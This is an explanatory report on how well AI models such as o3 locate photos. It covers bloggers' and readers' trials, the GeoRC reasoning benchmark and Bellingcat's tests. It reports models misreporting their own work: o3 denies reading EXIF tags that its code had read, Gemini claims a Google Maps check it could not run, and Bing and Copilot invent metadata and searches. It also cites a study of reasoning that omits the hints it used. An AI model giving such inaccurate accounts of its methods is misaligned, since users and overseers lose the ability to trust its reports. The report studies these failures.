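Patterson's critics on Hacker News cared more about whether o3 had used a shortcut than about which one. One argued that EXIF data had only been a guess at how the model might be cheating, so a test that removed the metadata but allowed search had missed the point of the complaint. The same user objected to the headline because "beats a Master-level player" implies that both sides played the same game. A title saying that o3 didn't need EXIF data would have been accurate from the start.

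Another critic noted that anyone can get an excellent score on a city scene by looking up a couple of businesses. If a test allows this, the score no longer measures differences in what people and models know. Alex Zavoluk, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, raised a similar objection to the trials there, because GeoGuessr players don't normally search the internet while they play.

Patterson replied that the aim had been to show what o3 could do with a photo, and that search also takes some ability. A model has to pick out the right detail and choose a useful query, whereas reading GPS tags takes no understanding of the scene. Other commenters added that looking things up is sensible outside a game. It makes no difference to someone worried about a stranger finding their house from a photo whether the model recognized the hill or searched for the taxi.

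Some commenters questioned whether search and knowledge can be clearly separated. A model trained on much of the web may already have learned a firm's address, so it wouldn't need to search for it. One commenter found it natural to credit a model with whatever it had learned in training but felt that letting it consult a huge local library would be cheating, and admitted that this distinction was hard to justify. Another, responding to the comparison with human players, said that a person might well recognize the web address of a large university, but nobody could memorize every small business.

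Deciding whether to allow web search is easier when the tester states what the test is for. A test of how easily someone could locate a stranger's photo should allow search, because the person looking would have it. A test of how much the model can infer from the picture has to turn search off, and for that purpose Patterson's two repeated rounds are better evidence than the final score. A contest with a human player can use either rule as long as it applies to both sides. One commenter expected that allowing search for both would favour the human if time were not an issue.

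## Scott Alexander's private photos and his readers' repeats

In late April 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a photo of a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach, near Monterey in California. Its stated reasons were the tan sand, the medium surf, the style of a kite and the grey winter sky. According to Astral Codex Ten, commenters suspected that it had really used hidden metadata, Piper's IP address or a memory of where she lived. *OpenAI o3's GeoGuessr Skills Reveal Something Deeply Unsettling About AI* (Romero, 2025) describes the photo as free of metadata, but that doesn't rule out the use of her IP address or a memory of where she lived.

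Repeats reported by readers in the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, make those two more plausible. A reader from the UK gave o3 the beach photo several times, in both ordinary and temporary chats. o3 guessed Cornwall without Piper's prompt and Camber Sands, in south-east England, with it. ChatGPT had information that this reader was from the UK. Another reader got guesses of beaches in the UK and France and suspected that o3 was drawing on earlier chats. These guesses are more than 8,000 km from Marina.

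The photo probably fits many beaches, with o3's choice influenced by information it had about its user. If the sand and surf alone had identified Marina, the reader's country should have made no difference. Piper's result is therefore poor evidence that o3 can find a beach from the picture alone, though it still took some skill or luck, since even a strong hint of California would have left a very long coast to choose from.

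### Piper's prompt

Piper attributed much of o3's success to a very long prompt. The prompt requires o3 to list up to ten things it can see, interpret the clues by category (plants, rocks, buildings, road culture, shadows) and name five candidate regions, the first and last at least 160 km apart. o3 then has to choose the most likely region, state what would disprove that choice, and compare it with neighbouring places before giving a final answer. Piper developed the prompt by asking o3 after each mistake how it could have avoided the error.

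When Goedecke used this prompt on the same 200 public photos, o3's median distance error rose from 83 km to 102 km. It placed 59 photos within 25 km with the prompt and 58 without it. A difference this small could be chance, but 200 photos should have been enough to show a marked improvement. Goedecke argues that o3 was already good at the task, so people who gave it an elaborate prompt saw good results and credited the prompt.

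This matters for Alexander's test because he used Piper's prompt throughout. He also gave the prompt's absence as one reason Patterson's match might have understated o3's skill. Goedecke's result gives little support to that argument.

### Alexander's precautions

Alexander published his test by 2 May 2025, when Romero discussed it. The first picture was a Street View scene, and the others were old personal photos he had never put online. The model could not have memorized those photos, but it could have searched for other people's pictures of the same places. One reader ran Alexander's photo of his former house through Google's reverse image search and found the house on a property website, photographed from a different angle. Other commenters got the same result.

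To remove the metadata, Alexander took a screenshot of each picture, pasted it into Microsoft Paint and saved it again. A reader who tested o3 on photos from Siberia also renamed the files, because o3 seemed to take clues from their names.

Only one picture, probably the one of a dorm room in California, came from within a thousand miles of where Alexander was living. For the rest, his IP address would have pointed o3 to the wrong place. Distance does less to rule out help from past chats, because a conversation about a trek in Nepal would help o3 place a photo of Nepal wherever the user lived. Alexander wrote that he had never given o3 any reason to think he had been to Nepal. But he was sharing his wife's subscription, so the account's history wasn't only his, and his list of precautions doesn't include turning off memory, which Willison had done.

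Finally, Alexander flipped every picture horizontally to make it harder to match with Street View, which mattered most for the one picture that came from there. Flipping also damages legitimate clues, because text reads backwards, cars appear to drive on the other side of the road, and a familiar ridge has the wrong outline. It has little effect on rocks, grass and water. But the house had a number on it, which o3 tried to read using image filters. The digits would have been reversed, which may partly explain why it failed.

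### The six pictures

| Picture | True location | o3's first guess | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grassland | Near Amistad, New Mexico, by the Texas border | Llano Estacado; when pressed, west of Muleshoe, Texas | 177 km (110 miles) |
| Rocks with an invented flag | Trail from Gorak Shep to Kala Pattar, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, ±8 km | Within the stated margin |
| Dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | A large public university, such as Ohio State | 3,400 km |
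| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest | 3,000 km |
| Close-up of brown water | Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | Ganges near Varanasi, India | 1,800 km |
| House with the same lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota | 840 km |

These guesses average about 2,500 points by the approximate GeoGuessr formula, compared with o3's 4,636 in the match against Patterson. Alexander was looking for increasingly impossible pictures, so a low average is unsurprising. He was impressed by the guesses for the grassland and the rocks.

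The Llano Estacado, a plain of roughly 300 by 100 miles, includes the correct spot. Alexander thought o3 had settled on it too quickly, based on grass and sky. A reader then ran the same picture three times, with the same prompt, in new temporary chats. o3 chose eastern Colorado twice and a spot just over the Kansas line once, all about 330 to 380 km from the true location. The reader counted all three as failures, though each would earn around 3,900 or 4,000 points in GeoGuessr. After being told it was wrong, o3 switched to a military base in Alberta, about 1,700 km away. o3 recognized the High Plains consistently, but its choice of the Texas–New Mexico border in Alexander's run was partly luck.

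o3 correctly dated Alexander's dorm room photo to between 2000 and 2007 (he took it in about 2005), but it didn't identify the place. It offered Ohio State only as a typical example. If o3 knew that its user lived in California, that didn't help it locate the room.

o3 ranked the Mekong fourth for the brown water, on the reasoning that dams now trap the silt and have turned the lower river from brown towards blue-green. Alexander's photo was from 2008. When he added the year in a new chat, o3 ranked the Mekong first but placed the photo near Phnom Penh. He said this was off by over a thousand miles, which may be right along the river, but the straight-line distance is about 1,100 km. He also couldn't rule out that o3 had carried something over from the first chat.

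o3 gave a 70% chance that the house was in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area and about 10% to Michigan and Ontario combined. Alexander looked up the street o3 had named and found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood.

### Whether o3 searched the web

None of Alexander's precautions prevented web search. Piper's prompt allowed it, but only after o3 had chosen a tentative leading location and the user had approved the search. o3 could then compare the photo with property listings, state park pictures and holiday photos. Alexander's post doesn't mention giving approval, and he published o3's thought process only for the grassland photo.

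The best sign of a web search is o3's explanation of the Nepal guess. According to a reader, o3 cited "photo galleries of the Gorak Shep-EBC trail showing identical rubble field" (EBC is Everest Base Camp). That sounds like something o3 had just looked up, but it could equally be invented, because Piper's prompt includes a warning that o3 tends to imagine having checked satellite imagery when it hasn't.

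Search alone probably couldn't have produced o3's answers, though. One commenter pointed out that o3 could not do reverse image searches, so it would have had to describe the scene in words. Searching for grey rubble beside a high path might have suggested Nepal, but o3 could have searched for the Gorak Shep trail only if it had already thought of it.

Romero suspected that o3 might be finding similar pictures online and copying their locations. The house photo also suggests otherwise, since Google's image search found the right address that way while o3 chose the wrong state. Another reader reported that Claude, without extended reasoning, identified Nepal from the rocks and the Great Plains from the grassland. This suggests that a model can identify the country from the picture, but it doesn't explain how o3 identified the trail.

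### Readers' own photos

A reader called Disordered Fermion did the most thorough repeat, using o3 and Piper's prompt on ten of their own photos. Fermion pasted each photo into Paint to remove the metadata and started a new chat for each. Astral Codex Ten reprinted the results.

| True location | o3's guess | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Central Illinois | Honshu, Japan | 10,500 km |
| Spruce Knob, West Virginia | Mount Rogers, Virginia | 280 km |
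| College Park, Maryland | Lansing, Michigan | 760 km |
| Jerusalem | Jerusalem; when pressed, the Valley of the Cross | Under 1 km |
| A resort on the Gulf of Papagayo, Costa Rica | The gulf; when pressed, the resort | None |
| Buffalo, New York | South Wales | 5,500 km |
| Ford Piquette plant, Detroit | Packard building, Detroit | 3 km |
| Fort Frederick State Park, Maryland | The same park | None |
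| Gatlinburg, Tennessee | Atlanta, Georgia | 230 km |
| Six Flags, New Jersey | Southern California | 3,800 km |

The median error is about 255 km, but hardly any errors were close to that. Four guesses were within 3 km of the correct location, and three were on the wrong side of a continent or an ocean.

A reader with unpublished photos of Siberian streets had worse results, despite using o3, Piper's prompt, screenshots and neutral file names. o3 recognized Russia when the photos showed Russian writing or a flag, but without them it sometimes named the wrong country. Even when the country was right, its guess was usually thousands of kilometres off.

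Alexander first suspected that o3 was good at nature and bad at buildings, because it had succeeded with the beach and the rocks but failed with the house and the Siberian streets. He asked the reader to try a natural scene, and the reader used one from Bashkortostan, a Russian region around the southern Urals, with nothing man-made in view. o3's leading guesses were Poland, Pskov in western Russia, Germany, the United States and Sweden. This was a fair test, and the result went clearly against Alexander's idea, though one photo can't refute a tendency.

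The reader Torches Together reported a similar failure with a clear photo of a landscape in Kyrgyzstan that showed plenty of rock and vegetation. o3 guessed Colorado, which is about 11,000 km away (the reader said over 6,000 km). On a second attempt it suggested Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Argentina, but nowhere in Central Asia. The same reader also tried a photo of a French town square that included a shop sign with letters hidden in two places. o3 spent more than five minutes working out the shop's name, which the reader thought a person would have seen at once, and took over 15 minutes in all to find the exact location.

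Some of these failures are also evidence against the idea that o3 depends on the user's location. In later comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader described giving o3 a Street View picture taken just outside the reader's own house. o3 struggled even with hints about a hill and the camera's direction, and when the reader named the county, it still got the position within the county wrong.

### Tourist spots

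Fermion suggested that o3 does best at tourist spots, which Alexander called the most insightful rule of thumb he had found. It fits the results, since o3 did better with the Californian beach and the Nepalese trail than with the Michigan house and the Siberian streets. Another reader found that o3 could place a tree near Stonehenge on Salisbury Plain, but not a remote clearing in Virginia with distinctive mountains behind it. The reader counted only three pictures of the clearing online.

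Some apparent exceptions have other explanations. One reader was surprised that o3 identified a stretch of road on an almost uninhabited island in the Philippines. A comment that seems to be from the same person attributed this to their having asked ChatGPT for travel advice there months earlier. Another reader was stunned when a model named the right town in Latvia from a photo of a field of dandelions and a wooden pole. But the reader had taken the photo on a bicycle ride the same day, so their rough location could have been a strong hint.

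The rule also has exceptions that are harder to explain. o3 placed Six Flags in New Jersey, a large amusement park, on the other side of the country. When another reader gave it a photo of a much-photographed site in Budapest, it guessed Lisbon. Popularity seems to improve the odds of a good guess without guaranteeing one.

There are two ways in which popularity could help. A model that has seen thousands of labelled pictures of a trail may recognize its rocks and paths, which is place knowledge. Or it may have learned only that people photograph some places far more often than others, and choose the most popular place that fits. Betting on popularity works well on holiday photos and badly on a suburb or a Kyrgyz hillside. It is still visual inference, because the model has to narrow the scene down to a type of place first, but it takes much less knowledge of the place itself. (Some readers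 thought that OpenAI had trained o3 on GeoGuessr-style tasks, which could have taught it either habit.)

### The flag and Everest

This distinction matters most for the Nepal photo, given the objection that o3 had only made an educated guess of Everest. One reader recognized Nepal from the type of rock, then chose between the country's two most popular treks and picked the wrong one, about 300 km away. With slightly better luck, that reader would have matched o3's answer.

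Alexander replied to the Everest objection with details of o3's answer. Its coordinates, 28.00° N, 86.85° E, are closer to Everest Base Camp than to the true location. But o3 had rounded them to a hundredth of a degree, about a kilometre, and that margin covers the camp and almost covers the true location. o3's reasoning was also about the trail to the camp, which runs through Gorak Shep and close to Kala Pattar, where Alexander had been walking. He found this more accurate than naming only the camp.

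That is good evidence against the claim that o3 just answered "Everest", but weaker evidence against the claim that it guessed the most popular trek, because the trail to Base Camp is that trek. Cropping out the flag and running the photo again would have been the direct test.

Alexander tried two other mountains instead, using similarly vague photos he had never shown anyone. o3 correctly placed one on the upper slopes of Mount Fuji. It mistook the other, from Mount Olympus in Greece, for a limestone trail in the American Midwest, and its next four guesses were also wrong. When given the full photo instead of a cropped part of it, o3 ranked Mont Ventoux in France first and Olympus third.

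Alexander thought this fitted the tourist rule, since more people visit Fuji and Everest. The Olympus result also shows that o3 didn't name a famous mountain whenever it saw rocks. The Fuji result is less informative, because o3 might have given the same answer for another volcano in a similar climate. A reader who also recognized Fuji suspected this, and explained that it was the only volcano they had hiked. A few photos from less popular volcanoes would have tested the suspicion.

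### How much sixteen photos can show

Alexander's Nepal photo had no metadata, had never been online and was taken on the other side of the world, yet o3 located it to within a few kilometres. Even one such success shows that o3 can locate a photo without stored coordinates or the user's IP address. This supports Alexander's conclusion that Piper's result was "neither cheating nor coincidence", but it doesn't rule out that o3 used the user's location for her beach photo. When British readers tried that photo, o3 guessed British beaches.

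The test provides much less evidence about how often o3 succeeds. Alexander's six pictures and Fermion's ten can be compared with Goedecke's 200 because all three tests used o3, Piper's prompt and pictures without EXIF data. o3 placed five of Alexander's and Fermion's sixteen pictures (31%) within 25 km, and 59 of Goedecke's 200 (30%). Large errors were more common in the smaller set, where six of the sixteen guesses (38%) were off by over 1,000 km, compared with 20 of the 200 (10%).

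Three of those six bad misses were Alexander's photos of a dorm room, a lawn and a river, which he had chosen for their difficulty. The other three were Fermion's, and at Goedecke's rate a set of ten would include at least three bad misses about 7% of the time. The excess may be due to hard pictures and bad luck, or Goedecke's photos may have been easier for o3 because they were public and some were in its training data, but sixteen photos are too few to tell.

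The readers' other reports can't fill the gap, because people are more likely to post a result that amazed or disappointed them than an ordinary one. Private collections also contain many holiday photos, which favours a model that does well at tourist spots. The results may not apply to other models either. On Goedecke's photos, the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had median errors of about 160 km, nearly twice o3's.

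## GeoRC: whether an explanation shows how the model found the place

Testers who suspected a shortcut often looked for signs of it in o3's explanation of its guess. When o3 named Piper's beach, it cited sand, surf and a kite, and the reasoning summary for Willison's photo did not mention the user's location. Such explanations can rule out a shortcut only if a model that took one would have written something different.

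*GeoRC*, a benchmark published by Talreja, Diao and colleagues in January 2026, helps to answer this because it scores the reasons for a guess separately from the guess. It contains 500 Street View scenes from popular GeoGuessr maps and 800 "reasoning chains" by expert players, each a list of clues that ends with a conclusion about the location.

### How GeoRC scores an explanation

Three of the co-authors wrote the expert chains. Radu Casapu was the reigning GeoGuessr world champion, and Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam play in the game's Champion division, the top 0.01% of players. All three wrote chains for the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. Their guidelines asked them to describe what is visible and say where in the world it occurs. "This is an Austria bollard" gave too little detail, because a reader can't check it without already knowing what Austrian bollards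 look like.

The models received the picture and a prompt to act as a professional GeoGuessr player, guess the country and city, and list the evidence. Their chains are therefore explanations written on request, which may differ from the text a model produces while working out an answer.

A small language model, Qwen3-4B, does the scoring. It compares each point in a model's chain with the whole expert chain and gives a mark out of 100 for how well the expert's points support it. The average of these marks is the precision. It then compares each of the expert's points with the model's chain, and that average is the recall. The final score, F1, is high only if both are high:

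F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Points match only if they use the same type of evidence. A point about road markings gets no credit for agreeing with one about palm trees, even if both correctly suggest Malaysia.

Georgia Tech's *Geolocation*, a set of slides by co-author James Hays, works through an example from a jungle road in Malaysia. Gemini 3 and Diao both mentioned the yellow chevron sign and the tropical plants, but only Diao mentioned the double white centre lines. The precision was 78.5 and the recall 68, for an F1 of about 73. Gemini suggested the island of Penang, while Diao suggested the state of Terengganu, on the other side of the peninsula. Two reasoning chains can therefore agree well on the clues and still reach different locations.

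The automatic marks differed from human graders' marks by about 12 points on average. That is too imprecise to judge a single explanation, but the averages over 800 chains are much more stable, with 95% confidence intervals of less than two points either way.

### A list of clues written without the picture

In the most useful comparison for detecting shortcuts, Talreja and colleagues told a language model the country and city of each scene, without showing it the picture, and asked it to invent a reasoning chain. They also scored expert chains from unrelated scenes to find the bottom of the scale, and paraphrases of the correct expert chain to find the top.

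| Source of the chain | Agreement with an expert (F1) | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chain for a different scene | 1.9 | – |
| Language model told the location, no image | 18.1 | Given in the prompt |
| Four small open models | 22.4 to 29.1 | 58% to 69% |
| Five large closed models | 40.2 to 43.7 | 78% to 91% |
| Human experts, compared with each other | 56.7 | 90% to 97% |
| Paraphrase of the expert's own chain | 97.9 | – |

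Giving the model the location was enough to raise the score from 2 to 18. A model told that a photo is from rural Malaysia can mention palms, concrete poles and driving on the left, and some of these will be in the picture.

The small open models, which were given the image, scored only 4 to 11 points higher. On precision alone, the invented chains beat all four, scoring 27.9 against 22.3 to 26.8. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the small models, because they had to find the location first, and a chain written to support the wrong country will contain many wrong clues. They also named the right country in most scenes, which they couldn't have done without the image, so they evidently got more from it than their explanations conveyed.

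The large models' explanations scored about 60% of the way from the no-image baseline to the experts, so they did include details from the scene. But better explanations weren't accompanied by more accurate guesses. Of the five models, GPT-4.1 agreed most with the experts but had the lowest accuracy, at 78%, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed least and named the right country 90% of the time. The experts had a small advantage because they sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have.

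A model can therefore start from an answer and write a plausible list of clues for it, whether the answer came from the scene, a GPS tag or a caption found online. A score well above 18 wouldn't show that the model found the place from the scene, because a model that has read the coordinates can still look at the picture and choose details that fit. GeoRC has no baseline for a model given both the location and the image.

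An experiment by Zhang and Wang comes close to that missing case. In one version of their test with approximate location hints, three models had to fill in a checklist adapted from GeoRC before answering, describing the infrastructure, plants, architecture, script and terrain or writing "not visible". They completed it in at least 99.7% of cases, but their answers hardly changed. At sites that were hard to recognize, they named the hinted place itself in 22.1% of answers both with and without the checklist, so a completed checklist of visual evidence could accompany a location copied from the user.

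A model can also cite the same clue for very different answers. When Talreja and colleagues gave the open model Gemma 3 a rural scene at full size, it guessed North Dakota and cited power lines on poles as typical of North America. When they shrank the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, the model guessed Kharkiv in Ukraine and again cited the power lines.

GeoRC's score measures how closely an explanation resembles an expert's, so it could rise without the explanation describing more accurately how the model found the place. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (Yang and Deng, 2026) turns the written reasoning of GeoGuessr champions into a library of rules that a model consults for each photo. Yang and Deng report promising results on GeoRC for what they call reasoning faithfulness. The rules may lead a model to look more carefully at poles and bollards, or they may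 only lead it to mention them more often.

### Tool logs and written accounts

When a model runs code or searches the web, the software that carries out the request can record the code, the search terms and the results in a tool log. A complete log would show whether o3 had run a program to read a photo's EXIF tags. The model's own description of its method might not show this. In the chat that vessenes shared, o3 denied reading the tags although its code had done so.

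Models also report actions that never took place. In GeoRC, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a village scene in Ukraine and read some blurred letters on a bus stop as the start of "Zolotonosha", the name of a town. It then wrote that a search on Google Maps "confirms this exact location" and named a street. It had no access to Google Maps or any other tool. Talreja and colleagues found such claims in the chains of both open and closed models and called the error "false tool use". A tester who trusted Gemini's account would have blamed the answer on a web search. (Bing's chatbot similarly invented metadata in one of Bellingcat's tests.)

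In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases on average. These details included number plates and locations, and the researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on real images. A detailed description of a roof or hillside is therefore weak evidence that the model used it to reach its answer.

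Omissions are harder to notice than inventions, because the reader has to know what is missing. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested for omissions by adding hints toward a wrong option to 498 multiple-choice questions and giving the questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. If a model switched to the hinted option, another model judged whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

Two of the hints resemble shortcuts in photo geolocation. One was a metadata tag containing a supposed answer key. The reasoning acknowledged the tag in 70% of the 1,531 cases where it had changed the answer. The other hint told the model that it had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, much as ChatGPT's memory might. The reasoning acknowledged this in only 36% of 650 cases. These rates depend heavily on the method of judging. Omissions were still common under an alternative procedure, which gave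 acknowledgment rates of 60% for the metadata and 69% for the earlier conversation.

A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. This gap matters for o3 because ChatGPT showed users only part of the model's reasoning, and the missing part might have mentioned a hint.

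Young used text questions with false, fairly conspicuous hints, so the percentages don't carry over to photos with true coordinates. The hints were also part of the prompt, so they resemble coordinates that an app adds to the user's message more than tags in a file. A model can read those tags only by running a program, which leaves an entry in the log.

An empty log therefore can't rule out every shortcut, because it would look the same whether a model had worked out the location from the scene, recalled a memorized image or used the approximate location supplied by the chatbot. A log entry showing that a model read coordinates also doesn't prove that the model relied on them, since it may not have needed them.

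### Right answers with poor reasons

Neither a good explanation nor a poor one shows whether a model used a shortcut to find the place. In GeoRC, the models had no tools for searching the web or reading metadata, yet the large ones usually named the right country while giving reasons that were partly irrelevant or invented. They may have seen some of the Street View images in training, but most of the other shortcuts were unavailable.

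In an article from Georgia Tech, Hays asked why invented clues so often agree with the correct guess. If a model reasoned from things that weren't in the picture, it should often guess the wrong country. Hays believes that models implicitly recognize the place first and then go "hunting for evidence to support that". GeoRC doesn't measure how often invented clues fit the right answer, so his claim that they often do is an expert's impression. If he is right, the invented clues show that the model chose its answer before finding reasons for it, but they don't show whether it got that answer from the scene.

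People do something similar. In the Georgia Tech slides, Hays says experts first recognize a place from "vibes" built up through experience, too quickly for real detective work. He says the experts' chains may also be justifications written after the decision, but considers them accurate and useful either way. A scene usually contains more clues than anyone needs, and each expert chose only some of them, so their average agreement of 57 with one another doesn't mean that nearly half of their clues were wrong.

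One hilly scene in the slides was difficult even for Casapu, who noted dry ground, a few shrubs, a eucalyptus plantation and apparently wooden electricity poles that "would fit with Uruguay". Diao also chose Uruguay and gave a better reason, a road sign on a thick white post that is almost unique to the country. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a longer and more confident explanation for Uruguay and named a particular road near the town of Minas, but it described the poles as concrete. GPT-5 gave an equally detailed list of clues for central Portugal. A reader judging the four explanations only by detail and confidence would have trusted the one from Casapu, the world champion, least.

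## Bellingcat's tests from 2023 to 2026

Investigators at Bellingcat routinely work out where photos and videos were taken, usually to check a claim about a war or a crime. Between 2023 and 2026 they ran four rounds of tests on AI models, mostly with pictures from their own phones and cameras. The later rounds tested many models on the same photos, unlike the bloggers' trials of o3.

### Invented camera settings in 2023

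In the summer of 2023, Dennis Kovtun, a fellow at Bellingcat, tried Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard on street photos from Edmonton and Ottawa. According to Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, Kovtun told the chatbots the city and the date and asked for precise coordinates, because an investigator often already knows the general area. Kovtun also removed the EXIF metadata, as most social media platforms do, so the files resembled the ones investigators usually work with.

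Both chatbots did badly. Bing placed a photo of Edmonton's City Hall at the High Level Bridge, about 1.5 km away, though the picture shows no bridge. It gave the same answer for a photo of a shopping centre across the square. Both chatbots recognized City Hall only after Kovtun described its pyramid-shaped glass roof. Bing then changed its answer for the shopping centre to City Hall, which was only about 80 metres off, but it cited the pyramid roof, which is not in that picture.

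A distance score would have hidden all this, because when the prompt includes the city, a guess within 20 km of the right spot earns more than 4,900 of GeoGuessr's 5,000 points.

Kovtun told Bing that the Ottawa photo, which showed a downtown street corner, had no usable EXIF data. Bing still gave a camera model, exposure settings and a time for the picture, and reported that the flash was off. It also described a reverse image search that had led it to a Flickr album, where a similar picture had a pin on a map. The link to the album returned an error, and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy.

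Bing's coordinates were only about 200 metres from the corner. It gave the same coordinates, to four decimal places, for a second method, which supposedly involved clicking on a point in Google Maps near the middle of Wellington Street. Two separate methods would be unlikely to agree to within about ten metres on the same wrong spot, so Bing probably generated one guess at central Ottawa and two accounts of how it got there.

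Bing thus claimed to have used at least one shortcut that it hadn't, as Gemini 2.5 Pro later did with Google Maps in GeoRC. Bing certainly invented the camera settings, because Kovtun had removed the data they would have come from. It is less certain that Bing invented the reverse image search, since it might have had an old link from a page that no longer existed. Bard also said that a reverse image search for the City Hall photo had found no matches, which is hard to believe for one of the best-known buildings in Edmonton.

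In the Tow Center's 2025 test of press photos, Microsoft's Copilot behaved like these two chatbots. According to Columbia Journalism Review, it claimed to have extracted EXIF metadata from a screenshot that had none, searched with Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, and used Shadow Finder, a tool made by Bellingcat. It concluded that a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

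### Google Lens as a baseline in June 2025

By April 2025 Bellingcat was trying newer models. In a comment that Willison reposted, its founder, Eliot Higgins, wrote that they had "improved dramatically" since 2023 but that a person still had to check the result. In June Bellingcat ran its next full round, in which 20 models each had one attempt at 25 of its staff's holiday photos, for a total of 500 trials. The photos came from every continent and ranged from city streets to remote countryside. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dokáže z jediné fotky zjistit, kde bydlíte nebo pracujete*, they were previously unpublished and had no metadata.

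This time the models got no city or date. The prompt was only "Where was this photo taken?", according to *Saturday OSINT Special!*, Osint Club's summary for a group of amateur investigators.

Bellingcat also ran the photos through Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. Even if a photo is unpublished, Lens can find other people's pictures of the same place, as Google's image search did with Scott Alexander's former house. Lens therefore gives a rough measure of how well someone could locate a photo just by matching it against public pictures.

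Without such a baseline, nobody can tell how much a model's score depends on the choice of photos. Suppose a model correctly locates 15 of 25 photos. If Lens also locates 15, the set may contain a lot of well-known buildings, and the model has added little to a tool investigators already had. If Lens locates only five, the model must have done something picture matching can't do, such as reading a half-hidden sign or recognizing a type of soil.

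Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, did better than Lens. The best was o4-mini-high, a version of o4-mini that spends more effort on reasoning. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a post on a map blog, notes that their lead over Lens was not large and that the other models, including Gemini, did worse than Lens. Claude came last and refused to answer more often than the others.

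These results are much less dramatic than the reports two months earlier of o3's "scary" skill. The Map Room attributes the difference largely to the comparison with Lens, and adds that the privacy risk may not depend on which kind of technology someone uses. A stranger with a photo of a house could have tried Lens years before.

A model could also have a higher average score than Lens while locating mostly the same photos. The photos that matter for visual inference are those that a model locates and Lens does not. One may be a scene in the foothills of the Swiss Jura near Zurich, which only o4-mini located, according to Osint Club. A single photo could be luck, but a list of such photos for each model would have been better evidence of visual inference than the ranking.

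A model that beats Lens could still have used web search. Centrum.cz reports that the clue in one case was an address on letterboxes in the corner of the picture, and in another it was part of a company's name on a passer-by's reflective vest. A model could read the name and look up the company, much as o3 did with the taxi firm in Austria. The Lens baseline accounts for image matching but not for text searches. Separating those searches from the model's own knowledge would take a second run with search turned off, like Patterson's.

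### Retiring photos in August 2025

Bellingcat repeated the test in August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5. Bellingcat dropped five of the 25 photos because they had appeared in the June article.

A private test set becomes less useful in this way whenever its owners explain their results. Readers want to see the photos and learn where they were taken, but an article that shows them this puts each photo and its location on the same web page. A model with web search can find that page, and a later model may train on it. Two months is a short time to train and release a new model, so search was probably the bigger danger in August. For models released a year later, the bigger danger could be either search or training.

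Dropping the photos was the right decision, but it left a smaller set, in which each photo counts for more in the average. Bellingcat lost a fifth of its set to one article, and at five photos per article the whole set would last for only five articles. The August article also prints at least one more of the photos, of a beach in the Netherlands. The remaining set may also differ in difficulty, because journalists tend to print the pictures with the best stories. A score from June is therefore comparable with one from August only if both cover the same 20 photos.

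Uploading a photo to a chatbot may also make it less useful for later tests, because a company that trains on its users' chats could end up with the photo in its training data even if no article ever shows it. This matters less if the tester never tells the chatbot the right answer.

Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* scored each answer in this round from 0 to 10. An accurate and specific place, such as a neighbourhood, trail or landmark, earned 10, and no attempt earned 0. This scale suits investigators better than the GeoGuessr score because it rewards a usable answer. But a model that declines to guess gets the lowest mark, so the scale partly measures willingness to answer. Claude's refusals in June would have lowered its score on this scale, regardless of what it could see in the photos.

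Google AI Mode, a version of Google's search page that answers with a Gemini model, ranked first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its slower Thinking mode. For a photo of a city street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high had named the right street, while GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country. Goedecke's later comparison of o3 with newer GPT models also suggests that the newer models are worse at geolocation.

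Two details weaken the comparison between OpenAI's models. GPT-5 Pro, the most expensive version, did not improve on o4-mini-high, but Bellingcat ran it on only five of the hardest photos. OpenAI had also removed o4-mini-high from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, so the older model's answers in the August ranking probably date from June, and nobody could run it again to see how much its answers varied.

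### The beach at Noordwijk

The photo that best separated the models shows a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. In June, most of the older models named the right country, but many chose Scheveningen, a seaside resort about 17 km to the south-west that also has a Ferris wheel, though on a pier. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro later chose a beach in France. Google AI Mode was the only model in either round to name Noordwijk.

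A guess of Scheveningen would lose fewer than 60 points under the GeoGuessr formula, but for an investigator it is the wrong town. The mistake came from matching one striking object without checking what it stood on.

AI Mode may have succeeded by searching the web as well as analysing the picture. Google describes it as its "most powerful AI search". It could have identified the coast as Dutch from the picture, as the older models did, and then searched for seaside towns with a Ferris wheel near the dunes. A page about a summer fair in Noordwijk would have been enough to identify the town.

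The comparison with Google's other products loosely supports this. AI Mode runs on a version of Gemini 2.5, yet it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research, which also searches the web at length. Since the underlying models were related, the difference could lie in the search. Columbia Journalism Review found that most chatbots at the time searched for a description of the picture, and that one description often fits many photos. "Ferris wheel by a beach hotel," for example, could describe many places. Google also owns the image index behind Lens, and if AI Mode could match the photo against that index, it didn't have to rely on a description.

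Google may also have tuned AI Mode's version of Gemini differently, which could have made it better at interpreting images. Running the same model without search would have shown which explanation was right, but ordinary users can't turn off search in AI Mode. The August ranking is a sound guide to which product an investigator should have used that month, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the models interpret a scene.

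### 52 new photos in October 2026

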